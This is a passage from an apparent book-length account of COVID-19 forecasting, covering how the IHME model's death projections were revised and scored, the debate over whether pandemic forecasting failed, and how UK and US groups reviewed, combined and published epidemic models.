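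Even the people presenting the White House range were unclear about what it assumed. In CNN's transcript, *White House Coronavirus Task Force Briefing* (2020), Birx says the range did not assume that every American would do everything asked of them. Some minutes later, a reporter asked for the low end with full mitigation, and Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease specialist, answered, "That was full mitigation." If 80,000 people had died, nobody could have said whether the projection was wrong or people had followed the guidance more closely than it assumed.

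Quartz reported that the administration cited the model among its reasons for extending the national distancing guidelines to 30 April, although Axios' *White House projects 100,000 to 240,000 U.S. coronavirus deaths* (2020) also mentions the bleak pictures from New York's hospitals. Theo Vos, a professor at IHME, told Quartz that the team was lucky to get a hearing at the White House.

### The revisions and the actual count

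The projected national death toll fell, rose, fell again and then more than doubled. CNN's *U.S. Coronavirus Death Toll Tops 14,000* (2020) reported that it was 60,000 on 8 April, down from about 80,000. The later figures are in KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed*, first published by the health news outlet STAT, and the Center for Health Journalism's *Tracking COVID-19 models can feel like a brutal roller coaster*.

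| Forecast | Projected US deaths by early August | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | 81,114 | 38,242 to 162,106 |
| April, at its lowest | About 60,000 | About 30,000 to 126,000 |
| Mid-April | 68,000 | 30,188 to 175,965 |
| 4 May | About 135,000 | Not reported |
| Actual count, 4 August | About 156,000 | |

The first forecast predicted the rise well, with deaths peaking in April at about 2,000 a day, but it was badly wrong about the decline. *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) reports 731 deaths for 1 June, when the model had expected about ten. Deaths fell much more slowly than they had risen, which the bell curve could not represent. In April, Vos had told Quartz to watch for a longer tail than the error function would predict.

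IHME's forecast assumed that states would keep their restrictions in place, but several began lifting them in late April. That partly explains why the forecast was too low for August, but not why it was too low for April. The US count passed 60,000 on 29 April, more than three months earlier than the model had projected. Deaths follow infection by more than two weeks, so nearly all of those people had caught the virus while the restrictions were in force.

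### The objections and IHME's answers

In *Caution Warranted*, published in a medical journal on 14 April 2020, the epidemiologists Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell agreed that hospitals might run out of beds and that distancing had to continue. But they objected that a statistical curve "with no epidemiologic basis" looked far more certain than it was.

"Caution Warranted", a 2020 critique of the IHME model, argued that distancing was unlikely to work equally well everywhere. China had imposed its strict measures after only 17 known deaths, and South Korea had tested widely enough to isolate cases early, so American states could not expect to copy those curves. The paper also compared the model's assumed bell shape to Farr's law, a nineteenth-century rule that epidemics rise and fall symmetrically, which had misled forecasters before. Early data can fit many curves that differ greatly in how long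 they last and how many people die.

The death counts were another weakness. Italy reported only hospital deaths, and in Bergamo unexplained extra deaths were several times the official COVID-19 toll. Slow reporting also makes deaths seem to grow more slowly than they do, which can distort forecasts that extend the early pattern. Jewell and colleagues expected that accounting for all these uncertainties would widen the intervals further. They also noticed that people were treating the top of the interval as the worst case, although the model implied that fewer than 5% of Americans would catch the virus. A larger epidemic would cause more deaths than the upper limit.

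They cited New York as an example of instability. On 27 March the model projected 10,243 deaths there, with an interval of 5,167 to 26,444. On 30 March it projected 15,546, with an interval of 8,016 to 22,255. The central estimate had risen by about half in three days, yet the interval had narrowed.

Vos replied that such changes were "well within the uncertainty bounds we predicted". That was true for New York, since 15,546 lies inside the first interval, but not for the revision of 4 May, because 135,000 was above the upper limit of about 126,000 that had accompanied the 60,000 figure. Vos also said that the team had started using a moving average of daily deaths so that a single day's count would shift the projection less.

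Murray replied that nobody should be surprised when the numbers changed as knowledge improved. "We're adapting as the data comes in and as we hear various scientific critiques," he said. The May version added a compartmental model of transmission to the curve and used data on people's movements, so it could represent what happens when restrictions end. In effect, IHME had accepted the main objection. Daniela Witten, a biostatistician at the same university but not at IHME, saw nothing wrong with updating a model. She blamed politicians for relying on a single model that was more optimistic than the rest.

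Jewell and colleagues had allowed that the model might be reliable for short-term projections. Other statisticians were already testing that.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of actual outcomes that fall inside the prediction intervals. If a forecaster's 95% intervals are well calibrated, about 95% of outcomes should fall inside them over many forecasts. A single miss doesn't show that the forecaster is overconfident, but a long run of misses does.

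In *Learning as We Go*, Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) treated the IHME model as a "black box" and compared its forecasts with the daily deaths in the Johns Hopkins University count. Their strictest test used next-day forecasts, which should be the easiest to get right. The forecasts covered the 50 states and the District of Columbia, so on each day the actual deaths should have fallen outside the model's 95% interval in two or three of the 51.

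| Date (2020) | Inside the interval | Below it | Above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| 31 March | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| 1 April | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| 2 April | 49% | 29% | 22% |

Each day, between 51% and 76% of states (26 to 39 places) fell outside the forecast intervals. The forecasts did not improve as the date came closer. For 1 April, 43% of states were inside the intervals published three days earlier, but only 24% were inside those published the day before.

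The model's predictions were mostly too high on 30 March and mostly too low on 31 March. The most likely explanation is late reporting, since 30 March was a Monday, when counts tend to be low after the weekend, and offices catch up on Tuesday. Part of the model's error therefore probably came from reporting delays.

Daily deaths also vary by chance. If a state can expect an average of 20 deaths a day and the deaths are independent, the actual number will be between 12 and 29 on about 95% of days, even if the forecast of the average is perfect. IHME's intervals reflected uncertainty about the effect of distancing and about differences between places, but apparently not this daily variation. They gave a range for the curve, while readers naturally took them as a range for the next day's deaths. The curve itself may have been sound, but the intervals were still wrong for the way people used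 them.

Coverage rose from 74% for 4 April to 84% for 13 April and 100% for 17 April. Marchant and colleagues found that the central estimates had not improved and that the intervals had become much wider. An interval of 300 to 2,000 deaths a day is almost sure to contain the actual number, but it is of little use to a hospital deciding whether to hire staff. Coverage of 100% for a 95% interval is a mild warning that the intervals may be too wide. From 17 April, the model's central estimates were too low for the rest of the month.

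The revision in early May narrowed the intervals again, and coverage fell to 45% for 2 May, 33% for 3 May and 23% for 4 May. This time the errors were mostly in the same direction, with 71% of states below the interval on 4 May. Those three days were a Saturday, Sunday and Monday, so late reporting probably explains some of the misses. On the Tuesday, coverage rose to 55%, and the misses were split fairly evenly between above and below the interval. Four days is a short test, but even the highest coverage, 55%, is poor.

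Because a forecaster can buy coverage with width, a fair score has to charge for both. The interval score does this for a 95% interval with lower limit l and upper limit u:

score = (u − l) + 40 × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

The score for a 95% interval is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better. The 40 is 2 divided by 0.05, and with that penalty forecasters get the best average score by publishing the interval they believe. Against a toll of 156,000 deaths, the late March national projection scores about 124,000, the width of its interval, because the interval contains the toll. The April interval, published with a projection of 60,000 deaths, is narrower, at about 96,000, but the toll is 30,000 above it, so it scores 96,000 + 40 × 30,000, or about 1.3 million. That is about ten times worse than the March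 score, even though the April forecast had more data behind it.

### Four models in New York

A model may forecast badly because the problem is hard, and comparing several models on the same problem helps show whether it is. In *A Case Study in Model Failure*, Chin, Samia and colleagues (2020) compared forecasts of daily deaths in New York State from 25 March to 5 June. They compared the IHME model with models from Youyang Gu (an independent data scientist), the University of Texas at Austin, and Los Alamos National Laboratory.

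| Model | First forecast | Share of daily counts outside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| IHME | 25 March | 45.7% for forecasts made in March; 26.0% for 3 April to 3 May; 47.4% from 4 May |
| Youyang Gu | 2 April | 31.1% over the whole period |
| Texas | 14 April | 14.6% one day ahead; 67.5% fourteen days ahead |
| Los Alamos | 16 April | 40.0% one day ahead; 9.1% fourteen days ahead |

No model was consistently the most accurate. The Los Alamos model's prediction intervals came closest to proper coverage, mainly at horizons of five days or more, but its forecasts began after New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, had made the major decisions. The other models' records also look a little better than they should, because a model that started in mid-April did not have to forecast the hardest weeks.

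Overall, only 10.2% of predictions fell within 10% of the count, but that is a harsh test for a daily number that fluctuates for administrative reasons. Chin and colleagues found that five sources gave different daily deaths for New York, and the four models had trained on three of them. One of the two Johns Hopkins series had a negative number of deaths on 19 April because of a correction. The *New York Times* count spiked in May because it added probable deaths to confirmed ones. Weekly totals would have evened out much of this variation. A scorer also has to compare each model with the count it was meant to predict, as Chin and colleagues did for their main figure.

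Errors in intensive care forecasts matter more, because hospitals use those forecasts to plan. Only IHME had published early ones. From 25 to 31 March, every forecast it made of how many intensive care beds New York would be using on 1 April was too high. The uncertainty intervals were 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide, and the true number still fell outside them. By late April the forecasts were too low instead, and the model projected that the state would need no intensive care beds by mid-May.

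Chin and colleagues link exaggerated bed forecasts to harm in New York nursing homes. A directive of 25 March led the state's hospitals to free beds by discharging more than 4,500 COVID-19 patients to nursing homes, and more than 5,800 people died in those homes. Some of them would have died anyway, since staff and visitors also brought in the virus. The IHME forecast is unlikely to have prompted the directive, because the institute released it the following day. At the time, Cuomo was citing other projections that the state would need up to 140,000 hospital beds and 40,000 intensive care beds. On 10 April the state had 18,569 COVID-19 patients in hospital and 4,908 in intensive care.

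Chin and colleagues concluded that models should pass performance tests, specified in advance as in a clinical trial, before officials see their results. A new model has no record to test in the first weeks of an epidemic, so this rule would have left officials without model results in March 2020. It would have been more useful in April, when forecasts could be compared with what had happened.

### Whether COVID-19 forecasting failed

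In June 2020 the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* introduced a debate on what the forecasting record meant. John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist known for his work on unreliable research, argued alongside Cripps and Tanner that forecasting had largely failed. Cripps and Tanner had also worked on both evaluations of the IHME model, and Ioannidis on the New York one, so the evaluations and this argument came from overlapping groups.

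"Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed" lists reasons for the failures, including poor data, the assumption that everyone mixes equally, secrecy about methods, groupthink, and the greater attention given to extreme forecasts. It also describes a long history of overestimates. In 2009, British planners allowed for 3,100 to 65,000 deaths from swine flu, and 457 people died. The upper number was a worst case and shouldn't be judged as a forecast, but even the lower number was nearly seven times the actual toll.

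Their examples from 2020 vary in quality. In April, a simulator from Massachusetts General Hospital indicated that lifting restrictions in Georgia, even gradually, could lead to more than 23,000 deaths within a month. Georgia lifted them, and 896 people died. This is a fair example of a failed forecast, because the condition was largely met. They also write that modellers expected New York to need 140,000 intensive care beds, but the newspaper report in their own table gives that number for all hospital beds.

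Another forecast that Ioannidis and colleagues listed as a failure turned out to be correct. On 10 June Ashish Jha, then director of the Harvard Global Health Institute, said the US would pass 200,000 deaths some time in September. They added it to their table two weeks later, well before September, because daily deaths had fallen below the 800 to 1,000 that Jha assumed. Deaths rose again over the summer, and the total passed 200,000 on 22 September.

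Ioannidis, a prominent critic of exaggerated forecasts, admitted that his own had failed. In early April he estimated fewer than 40,000 US deaths for the season, one of the most optimistic forecasts, but the count had reached 116,400 by 23 June. He wrote that he had behaved "like an expert (i.e. a fool)" by giving a number when the data could not support one. He had not allowed for late weekend reports or foreseen that nursing homes would still be unprotected. His forecast failed for the same reason as IHME's April figure: both put too much confidence in early deaths.

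Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, replied with two co-authors in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020). They argued that "both forecasters and their critics are wrong" because neither should be looking for a single predicted number. They treated pandemic deaths as fat-tailed, meaning that the chance of a death toll above x shrinks only slowly as x grows, in proportion to x^(−α). If α is 1, that chance halves each time x doubles. Pandemics killing one to two million people then add as much to the average as those killing two to four million, or four to eight million, and so on without end, so the average is infinite. Taleb and Cirillo had estimated from 72 historical pandemics that α is below 1, in which case each doubled range adds more than the one before. The real average must be finite because the world's population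 is, but past events would be a very poor guide to it.

Ioannidis and colleagues objected that those 72 were the most notorious outbreaks in history, and that thousands of smaller ones had left no record. Taleb and colleagues answered that they were studying only pandemics with more than 1,000 deaths, and that α stayed low when they re-estimated it from random selections of 30. Re-estimating α from parts of the list cannot show what the list is missing, but Taleb and colleagues still have the stronger argument, because α depends mostly on the largest events, which historians are least likely to have missed.

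The distribution does not rule out forecasting this pandemic in June 2020. It tells a government how bad an unknown new disease might be, which is a strong reason to act early. By June, antibody surveys and hospital records had greatly narrowed the range for this disease. Taleb and colleagues deny that such knowledge thins the distribution's tail, since the virus could mutate or spread uncontrolled. They are right about the next few years, but less so about the next four weeks, which is how far ahead most forecasters were looking by then.

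Ioannidis and colleagues wanted forecasters to publish a range of outcomes with probabilities. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, reviewed the debate in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020). He agreed with Taleb that "point forecasts are close to useless" but added that "distributional forecasts are really hard." The coverage figures for IHME's published ranges support him. The ranges were too narrow at first and again in early May, and very wide in between. Taleb and colleagues replied that such ranges are not only hard to produce but often uninformative, because past data rarely include the extreme events that matter most. They preferred to estimate α, which describes the extremes directly.

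Later evidence fits the "some" in Gelman's title. In *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021), the IHME team compared seven global models, including its own. Forecasts released in October 2020 had a median error of 1% one week ahead and 27% at twelve weeks, and the newer IHME model was among the two best at twelve weeks. These errors are for cumulative deaths, which are easy to predict because most of them have already happened. The US had about 210,000 deaths in early October and was adding some 5,000 a week, so a forecast of no deaths the following week would have been wrong by only about 2%.

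A better test is whether a model beats a naive guess, such as that next week will be the same as this week. Researchers ran this test for Germany and Poland after publicly registering their scoring rules on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that several of the models from thirteen teams beat the naive guess for deaths up to four weeks ahead, but for cases only over shorter periods. Most prediction intervals were too narrow. In the US, *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the models on the official list did worse than a forecast of no change in case numbers.

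Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because they follow infections that have already happened. Case forecasts were least reliable during surges, when they were most needed. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams and found that fewer than half of the 95% prediction intervals contained the actual number of cases as the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing. A model that does well in quiet months can have a good average record and still miss every turning point.

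### Scoring a scenario projection

A scenario projection can be wrong because the conditions it assumed did not hold or because the model was bad. Only outcomes from times and places where those conditions held can distinguish the two explanations.

The most careful attempt to check projections against what happened comes from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which gathered projections from several teams for up to a year ahead. Each round usually had four scenarios, combining two levels of one uncertainty, such as vaccine uptake, with two levels of another. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) first excluded every week after a variant not anticipated in the scenarios became dominant. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenarios whose assumptions about vaccination and variants were closest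 to what had happened. This left only 31% of all scenario-week combinations.

The evaluators chose which scenarios to score by the assumptions behind them, not by their results. If they had picked the scenario whose death count came closest to the actual one, any modeling group that published enough scenarios would have looked accurate.

The scenarios' assumptions stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average before an unexpected variant made them outdated. In the weeks when they stayed close, the combined projection's 95% intervals contained the observed number of deaths 78% of the time, compared with 42% for the typical single model. The evaluators could not check the levels of masking and distancing that several rounds assumed, because they found no adequate data. A team that wants its scenarios scored should therefore define their conditions in terms of something that people already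 measure.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

A forecast of 200,000 deaths may persuade people to stay at home and so reduce the number who die, whereas a weather forecast does not affect the storm. Fauci made a similar point at the briefing of 31 March, saying, "We don't accept that number, that that's what it's going to be." Taleb and colleagues argue that once a forecast leads people to act, nobody can judge it by its later accuracy. They interpret Fauci's June warning of 100,000 infections a day as a signal of what would happen if people did not act.

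Without limits, that argument would excuse any wrong forecast. Its defenders could say that the warning worked if fewer people died than predicted, and that people ignored it if more died. Ioannidis and colleagues called it their "worst nightmare" that scientists would credit lockdowns with the whole gap between predictions and deaths. Ruth Etzioni, an epidemiologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, had the same worry about IHME's projections. She told STAT that people would take the drop in them as proof that the government's response had prevented a catastrophe, when the original numbers had been shaky.

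IHME's forecast of 81,114 deaths already assumed that every state would adopt strict distancing and keep it in place. If the toll had been lower, distancing could have explained the difference only where people distanced more than the model assumed.

Timing also limits the objection that a forecast can fail because people react to it. Nearly everyone who dies within two weeks of a forecast caught the virus before it came out, so reacting to the forecast could not have prevented their infection. The objection therefore doesn't apply to Marchant and colleagues' one-day test, or to most of Chin and colleagues' fourteen-day test. It applies more to case forecasts, because a change in behaviour affects case counts within about a week. Government decisions also cause errors in long-range forecasts. Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023) found that forecasts were less accurate when governments changed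 the rules often and unpredictably.

An overly optimistic forecast can also become wrong because people act on it. The Center for Health Journalism reported that critics thought IHME's low numbers in April encouraged governors to reopen early. Nobody has measured this effect. If it was real, some of the deaths above the April projection happened because officials believed the projection.

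## Reviewing models when there are only days

Scoring a model's predictions against outcomes takes weeks, and in March 2020 ministers had to act on models that were a few days old. Journal review was no quicker, as Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) recount in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*. Their team, based mainly at the University of Manchester, had found that unchecked epidemics in Europe doubled every three days on average, while the most cited papers gave five to seven, and that a new restriction took at least nine days to show up in case counts. The team posted the paper online on 31 March and submitted it to a prominent journal that promised rapid review. The review took a month, and the journal rejected the paper, judging it sound but not new enough. The team rewrote it for governments that were planning to reopen, and the journal rejected it again, partly for being outdated.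 It appeared in July 2021.

Journals look for novelty as well as correctness. A second team that gets the same answer is more useful to a minister than a novel result, but scientific credit usually goes to whoever publishes a result first.

Several quicker checks can each do part of the work of journal review. The times in the table are rough.

| Check | Time needed | What it tends to catch | What it tends to miss |
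|---|---|---|---|
| Hand calculation from published figures | Hours | Results that contradict known deaths or hospital admissions | Errors of less than about twofold |
| Review by other epidemic modellers | One or two days | Doubtful inputs, methods that do not suit the question | Assumptions the whole field shares, bugs in the code |
| Review by scientists from other fields | One or two days | Statistical mistakes, conclusions that do not follow | Inputs that look reasonable but are wrong for the disease |
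| A second analysis by another team | Days | Bugs in one team's program, results that depend on one method | Errors in data or inputs that both teams use |
| Scoring of dated forecasts | Weeks | Inaccuracy and overconfidence | Faults in a model too new to have a record |

### The paper that is 80% right

In *What makes an academic paper useful for health policy?* (2015), Chris Whitty, who had just stepped down as chief scientific adviser to the UK's overseas aid department, wrote that governments often take complex decisions in days or weeks, and that academics underestimate this speed. He argued that a paper that is 80% right and arrives before the decision is therefore worth ten that are 95% right and arrive afterwards, provided the authors make clear what they had to leave out to finish in time. He also rejected the idea that policymakers need less rigour than academics do, since their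 decisions can affect vulnerable people.

His example was a 2014 model of Ebola in West Africa. It was wrong about which countries would suffer most, but it showed clearly how the epidemic would compound and helped prompt international action. The model was useful because its main finding did not depend on the part that was wrong.

In other models, a single uncertain input can determine the main result. Most of the Oxford model's inputs were reasonable, so by a simple count it was about 80% right, but its headline result depended on the one that nobody had measured. An early paper is therefore useful only if readers can find its weak part, so Whitty's condition matters at least as much as his arithmetic. Similarly, the AQuA Book, the UK government's guide to analysis, expects analysts who skip checks for lack of time to tell the decision-maker.

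### How SPI-M-O checked its members' work

Brooks-Pollock and colleagues describe how the group's secretariat, a team of scientists in the civil service, worked with the chairs to turn a policy question into one that a model could answer. At least two teams, and often more, then analysed it using their own methods. The other members reviewed the data and methods within days. The group, whose unofficial motto was "Tell me why I am wrong", then discussed the results at its weekly meeting before agreeing its consensus statement.

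The chairs and secretariat decided to merge the teams' results into single estimates only for the reproduction number and the projections for the next few weeks. For everything else, the members compared the results and put their joint judgement into words. When they could not agree, they reported the disagreement to show how uncertain the situation was. An average would have hidden it. A consensus in words is harder to score afterwards, though the group did compare its modelling with what had happened.

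*Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R* describes the weekly process for estimating the reproduction number in England. Teams submitted their estimates to a government unit, which combined them statistically and then discussed them with the modellers. They excluded a model only if it contained a clear error or behaved in a way that epidemiology could not justify, so members could not drop a result merely because it was inconvenient. But deciding what epidemiology can justify requires judgement, and the people judging had similar training.

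SPI-M-O put less emphasis on reproducibility. Some groups checked and published their own code, but the procedure did not require anyone to re-run another team's code. A second analysis can reveal a serious bug because the two answers will differ, but without the code it is hard to find out within days which team is wrong. People outside the group had even less information, since SPI-M-O published its consensus statements but not its minutes, according to *Science and policy in extremis*.

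The clearest test of the procedure was the doubling time. On 16 March SAGE estimated it at five to six days, in line with well-known papers based on early Chinese data. One of those papers had derived an R0 of 2.2 from a doubling time of 7.4 days, using generation times based on SARS, a related disease. Pellis and colleagues show that an R0 of 2.2 also fits an epidemic that doubles every 3.5 days, if people pass the virus on sooner. Modellers who agreed on R0 could therefore be wrong by a factor of two about how fast the epidemic was growing.

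On 20 March, two teams told SPI-M-O that cases were doubling every three days. Public Health England's modellers used English cases and deaths, while Pellis and colleagues compared several countries and added Italian hospital and intensive care data. SAGE quickly revised its estimate. The government closed pubs and restaurants the same day, and Pellis and colleagues believe their evidence contributed, although pressure for a lockdown was already growing. If cases double every three days, they grow eightfold in the nine days before a new restriction shows any effect, compared with about threefold under SAGE's earlier estimate.

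The procedure worked here, but late. Another team of SPI-M-O contributors had found fast growth in Chinese data in January and released the finding as a preprint. According to Pellis and colleagues, estimates from the most established groups and the most prestigious journals dominated the discussion. The teams behind the two analyses of 20 March were not complete strangers, as Pellis's co-authors included staff of Public Health England. The second analysis was valuable because it used different data.

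### RAMP

The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, set up a volunteer scheme called Rapid Assistance in Modelling the Pandemic (RAMP) in late March 2020. The Edinburgh group began working on CovidSim through this scheme. About 2,000 people and teams offered to help, 500 of them from outside universities. *The Royal Society RAMP modelling initiative* (2022), by Ackland, Panovska-Griffiths and colleagues who helped run the scheme, describes how it reviewed preprints in two stages.

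The first stage was an online forum where volunteers posted reviews of any preprint they chose. Most were experienced reviewers from outside epidemiology who could judge the method and statistics. The organisers found their reviews more constructive than those journals usually get, perhaps because the reviewers had picked papers that interested them. Letting reviewers choose also meant that an important but dull preprint could go unread.

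The second stage was a Rapid Review Group with more than 100 reviewers, mostly expert modellers. It often returned an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, as Dangerfield, Abrahams and colleagues report in *Getting the most out of maths*. Reviewers judged whether a study was reliable and relevant to current policy, and summarised its main assumptions in a short form for government advisers. By August 2020, according to the Royal Society's *Rapid Assistance in Modelling the Pandemic*, the forum had discussed more than 250 papers and passed on about 25. The Rapid Review Group had considered about 60 nominations, so more than half must have come from SPI-M-O and government. It had commissioned reviews of more than 40, usually two for each.

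Nobody can say how much effect these reviews had. SPI-M-O's members praised them at public events, but the group kept no record of how it used them, according to *RAMP Continuity Network*, a grant record from UKRI, the UK's research funding agency. The reviews began only in April, after newspapers had covered the Oxford model and the UK had locked down.

### How a forecast hub works

A forecast hub replaces the reviewer's opinion of a model with a score. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub opened in early April 2020 as a partnership between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) assesses the hub's forecasts of deaths.

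Every team forecast the same quantities, such as the deaths reported in California in each of the next four weeks. To be scored, a team had to give 23 quantiles for each quantity. A quantile is the number that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability, so the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are the ends of a 95% prediction interval. Teams submitted to a public archive by a weekly deadline and knew in advance that the organisers would score them against the Johns Hopkins University count. This made it hard to revise a forecast quietly or choose a flattering dataset. Of 3,555 submissions, 230 arrived or changed more than a day late, and the organisers accepted these based on the teams' public statements that they were correcting coding errors and had used no newer data.

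Cramer and colleagues scored the models with the weighted interval score, which combines the interval scores for 11 prediction intervals, from 10% to 98%, with the error of the central estimate. They divided each model's score by that of a baseline whose central estimate for next week's deaths was last week's count, and adjusted for how difficult each team's forecasts were to make. A result below 1 means the model had less error than the baseline.

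The hub also combined the submissions into an ensemble, which from late July 2020 used the median of all the models' values at each quantile. The evaluation covered 28 models, including the baseline and the ensemble, over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021.

| Forecast | Error relative to baseline | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| Best single model (UMass-MechBayes) | 0.63 | 93% |
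| IHME | 0.79 | 59% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| Least accurate model | 3.17 | 87% |

Of the 26 individual models, 17 did better than the baseline. The ensemble did only slightly better than the best of them, but nobody could have known in April 2020 which model that would be. The ensemble made the single best forecast less often than any other model, yet it ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time and was the only one to beat the baseline in every state and territory. The hub's organisers and many of the competing teams helped write the evaluation, but they published the forecasts and the scoring code, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

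The hub had a weakness in common with RAMP: it started late. Its first ensemble appeared in June 2020, after the first wave.

### Errors that averaging removes and errors it keeps

Suppose a hospital region will have 1,000 admissions next week, and four models forecast that number. In the first row of the table, each model makes its own mistake. In the second, all four also use the same wrong doubling time, which lowers every forecast by 300.

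| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate errors only | 1,300 | 800 | 1,100 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Separate errors and a shared one | 1,000 | 500 | 800 | 500 | 700 |

The separate errors cancel out in the average (exactly, because the numbers were chosen to do so), but the shared error remains in full. The gap between the highest and lowest forecasts is 500 in both rows, so a reader cannot tell from the models' agreement whether they share an error. In the second row, the only correct forecast is also the furthest from the others, so a committee looking for a consensus might well discount it.

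A formula shows how much shared error limits an ensemble. If each of n models has a typical error of s (its standard deviation), and the correlation between any two models' errors is c, then

typical error of the average = s × √(c + (1 − c)/n)

If ten models each have a typical error of 20% and their errors are uncorrelated, their average has a typical error of about 6%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average has a typical error of about 15%, and adding a thousand more such models lowers it only to about 14%, the same as averaging two models with uncorrelated errors.

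The Forecast Hub's models tended to err in the same direction, predicting too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, and the ensemble did the same. In some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. In its worst week for four-week forecasts, around the start of December 2020, 15 of 26 individual models beat it.

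### Combining scenario projections

The US Scenario Modeling Hub, set up in December 2020, applies the same approach to projections several months ahead. Its coordinators agree on the scenarios with public health officials, four to nine teams model them separately, and the hub combines the results. Howerton and colleagues found that the hub took an average of five weeks to publish after settling the scenarios. That is too slow for a decision due within days, and the hub abandoned one round because Omicron emerged before it could publish.

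The hub had to decide how to combine models that disagreed. Suppose one model's 95% interval is 1,000 to 2,000 deaths and another's is 5,000 to 6,000. Averaging the ends gives 3,000 to 4,000, a range that is very unlikely under both models. A linear opinion pool instead treats each model as a separate hypothesis with half the probability, so the combined interval runs from just over 1,000 to just under 6,000 and reflects the disagreement. From its fourth round, the hub used a version of this pool that leaves out the highest and lowest values.

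In the weeks when the scenarios' assumptions stayed close to reality, the ensemble's pooled 95% intervals did as well for cases and hospital admissions as for deaths, and they contained the observed values about twice as often as the typical single model's intervals. The ensemble ranked among the top three in 39 of 42 comparisons, and its error for deaths was 58% lower than that of a forecast of no change. However, its central projection correctly showed an increase in only 24% of the periods when numbers were rising.

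The hub's worst results came in the two rounds before the Delta wave of summer 2021. Its scenarios included the right range for how easily Delta spread, but the projections missed the size and timing of the wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest that protection from vaccines faded faster than expected and that people relaxed in early summer. If most teams made the same wrong assumption about immunity, combining their models could not correct it. Even so, the projections from both rounds showed that cases were likely to rise again.

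### The hubs in 2026

Both American hubs are still running. In October 2026, CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) predicted about 3,600 hospital admissions for the week ending 24 October, with a range of 2,500 to 5,800. The COVID-19 hub has also collected forecasts of emergency department visits since June 2025, according to CDC's *Behind the Model*. The influenza hub is larger. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) combined 53 forecasts from 43 groups on 2 December, and warned that such ensembles may miss rapid changes in trend.

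The Scenario Modeling Hub has moved on to questions about vaccination. Loo (2025) describes a round designed for federal vaccine advisers' discussions in June 2024. In the next round, the hub's nineteenth for COVID-19, eight teams modeled five scenarios for the timing and coverage of vaccination (*Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19 Vaccination*, 2026). In 2023, the EU's disease control agency launched RespiCast, a forecasting hub that covers 26 countries (*Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators*, 2025). A separate European hub, RespiCompass, produces scenarios.

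These hubs could start scoring forecasts of a new disease sooner than in 2020, because the teams, the format and the software already exist. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* presents shared software for running hubs and argues that the COVID-19 hub could probably have opened earlier with it.

### Insiders and outsiders as reviewers

Critics could object that SPI-M-O's members were reviewing their friends. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues mapped which contributors had published papers together and found five clusters around the main universities, with many links between them. They regard these ties as a strength, because people with a common language can start on a model's technical details immediately. But people who trained together and cite the same papers may also find the same assumptions too obvious to question. The doubling time estimate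 before 20 March is the best evidence for this worry, though members of the same network corrected it.

Outsiders can take up more of experts' time than they save. Dangerfield and colleagues recall that leading epidemic modellers, already overstretched, received a flood of messages from newcomers, some with no related expertise. There were too few specialists to review the resulting preprints, and useful ideas were overlooked. In the CovidSim dispute, reviewers who knew software but not epidemics also spent much of their effort on faults that barely affected the results.

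Yet outsiders found things that specialists had missed or not published. The Edinburgh physicists noticed that universities had stayed open in one of Report 9's input files, and statisticians who had not worked on the IHME model measured how often its intervals failed. Neither task required much knowledge of the virus. A specialist is more useful for checking whether an infection fatality rate or a generation time is plausible, and an outsider for checking whether the program matches the report and the conclusion follows from the results. If there are only two days and two reviewers, it makes sense to choose one specialist and one outsider.

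Outsiders who wanted to build rival models also had trouble getting data. RAMP supported new modelling teams partly to avoid "groupthink", but by August 2020 their work had hardly informed policy directly, because they struggled to get British disease data more detailed than the public figures. SPI-M-O's own teams often had the same trouble. Improving data access is easier than training physicists in epidemiology. A government can decide before the next emergency who may see the data and which reviewers it will call.

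## Publishing a model so that outsiders can judge it

Reviewers, rival teams and forecast scorers can work only with what a modelling group or a government makes public. On Saturday 31 October 2020, at the televised briefing where the prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced a second national lockdown for England, Patrick Vallance showed a chart of possible daily deaths over the winter. One of its four curves peaked above 4,000 deaths a day, roughly four times the worst days of the spring. MPs were due to vote on the lockdown the following Wednesday, but they did not have a full account of the assumptions behind the curves.

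### The briefing of 31 October 2020

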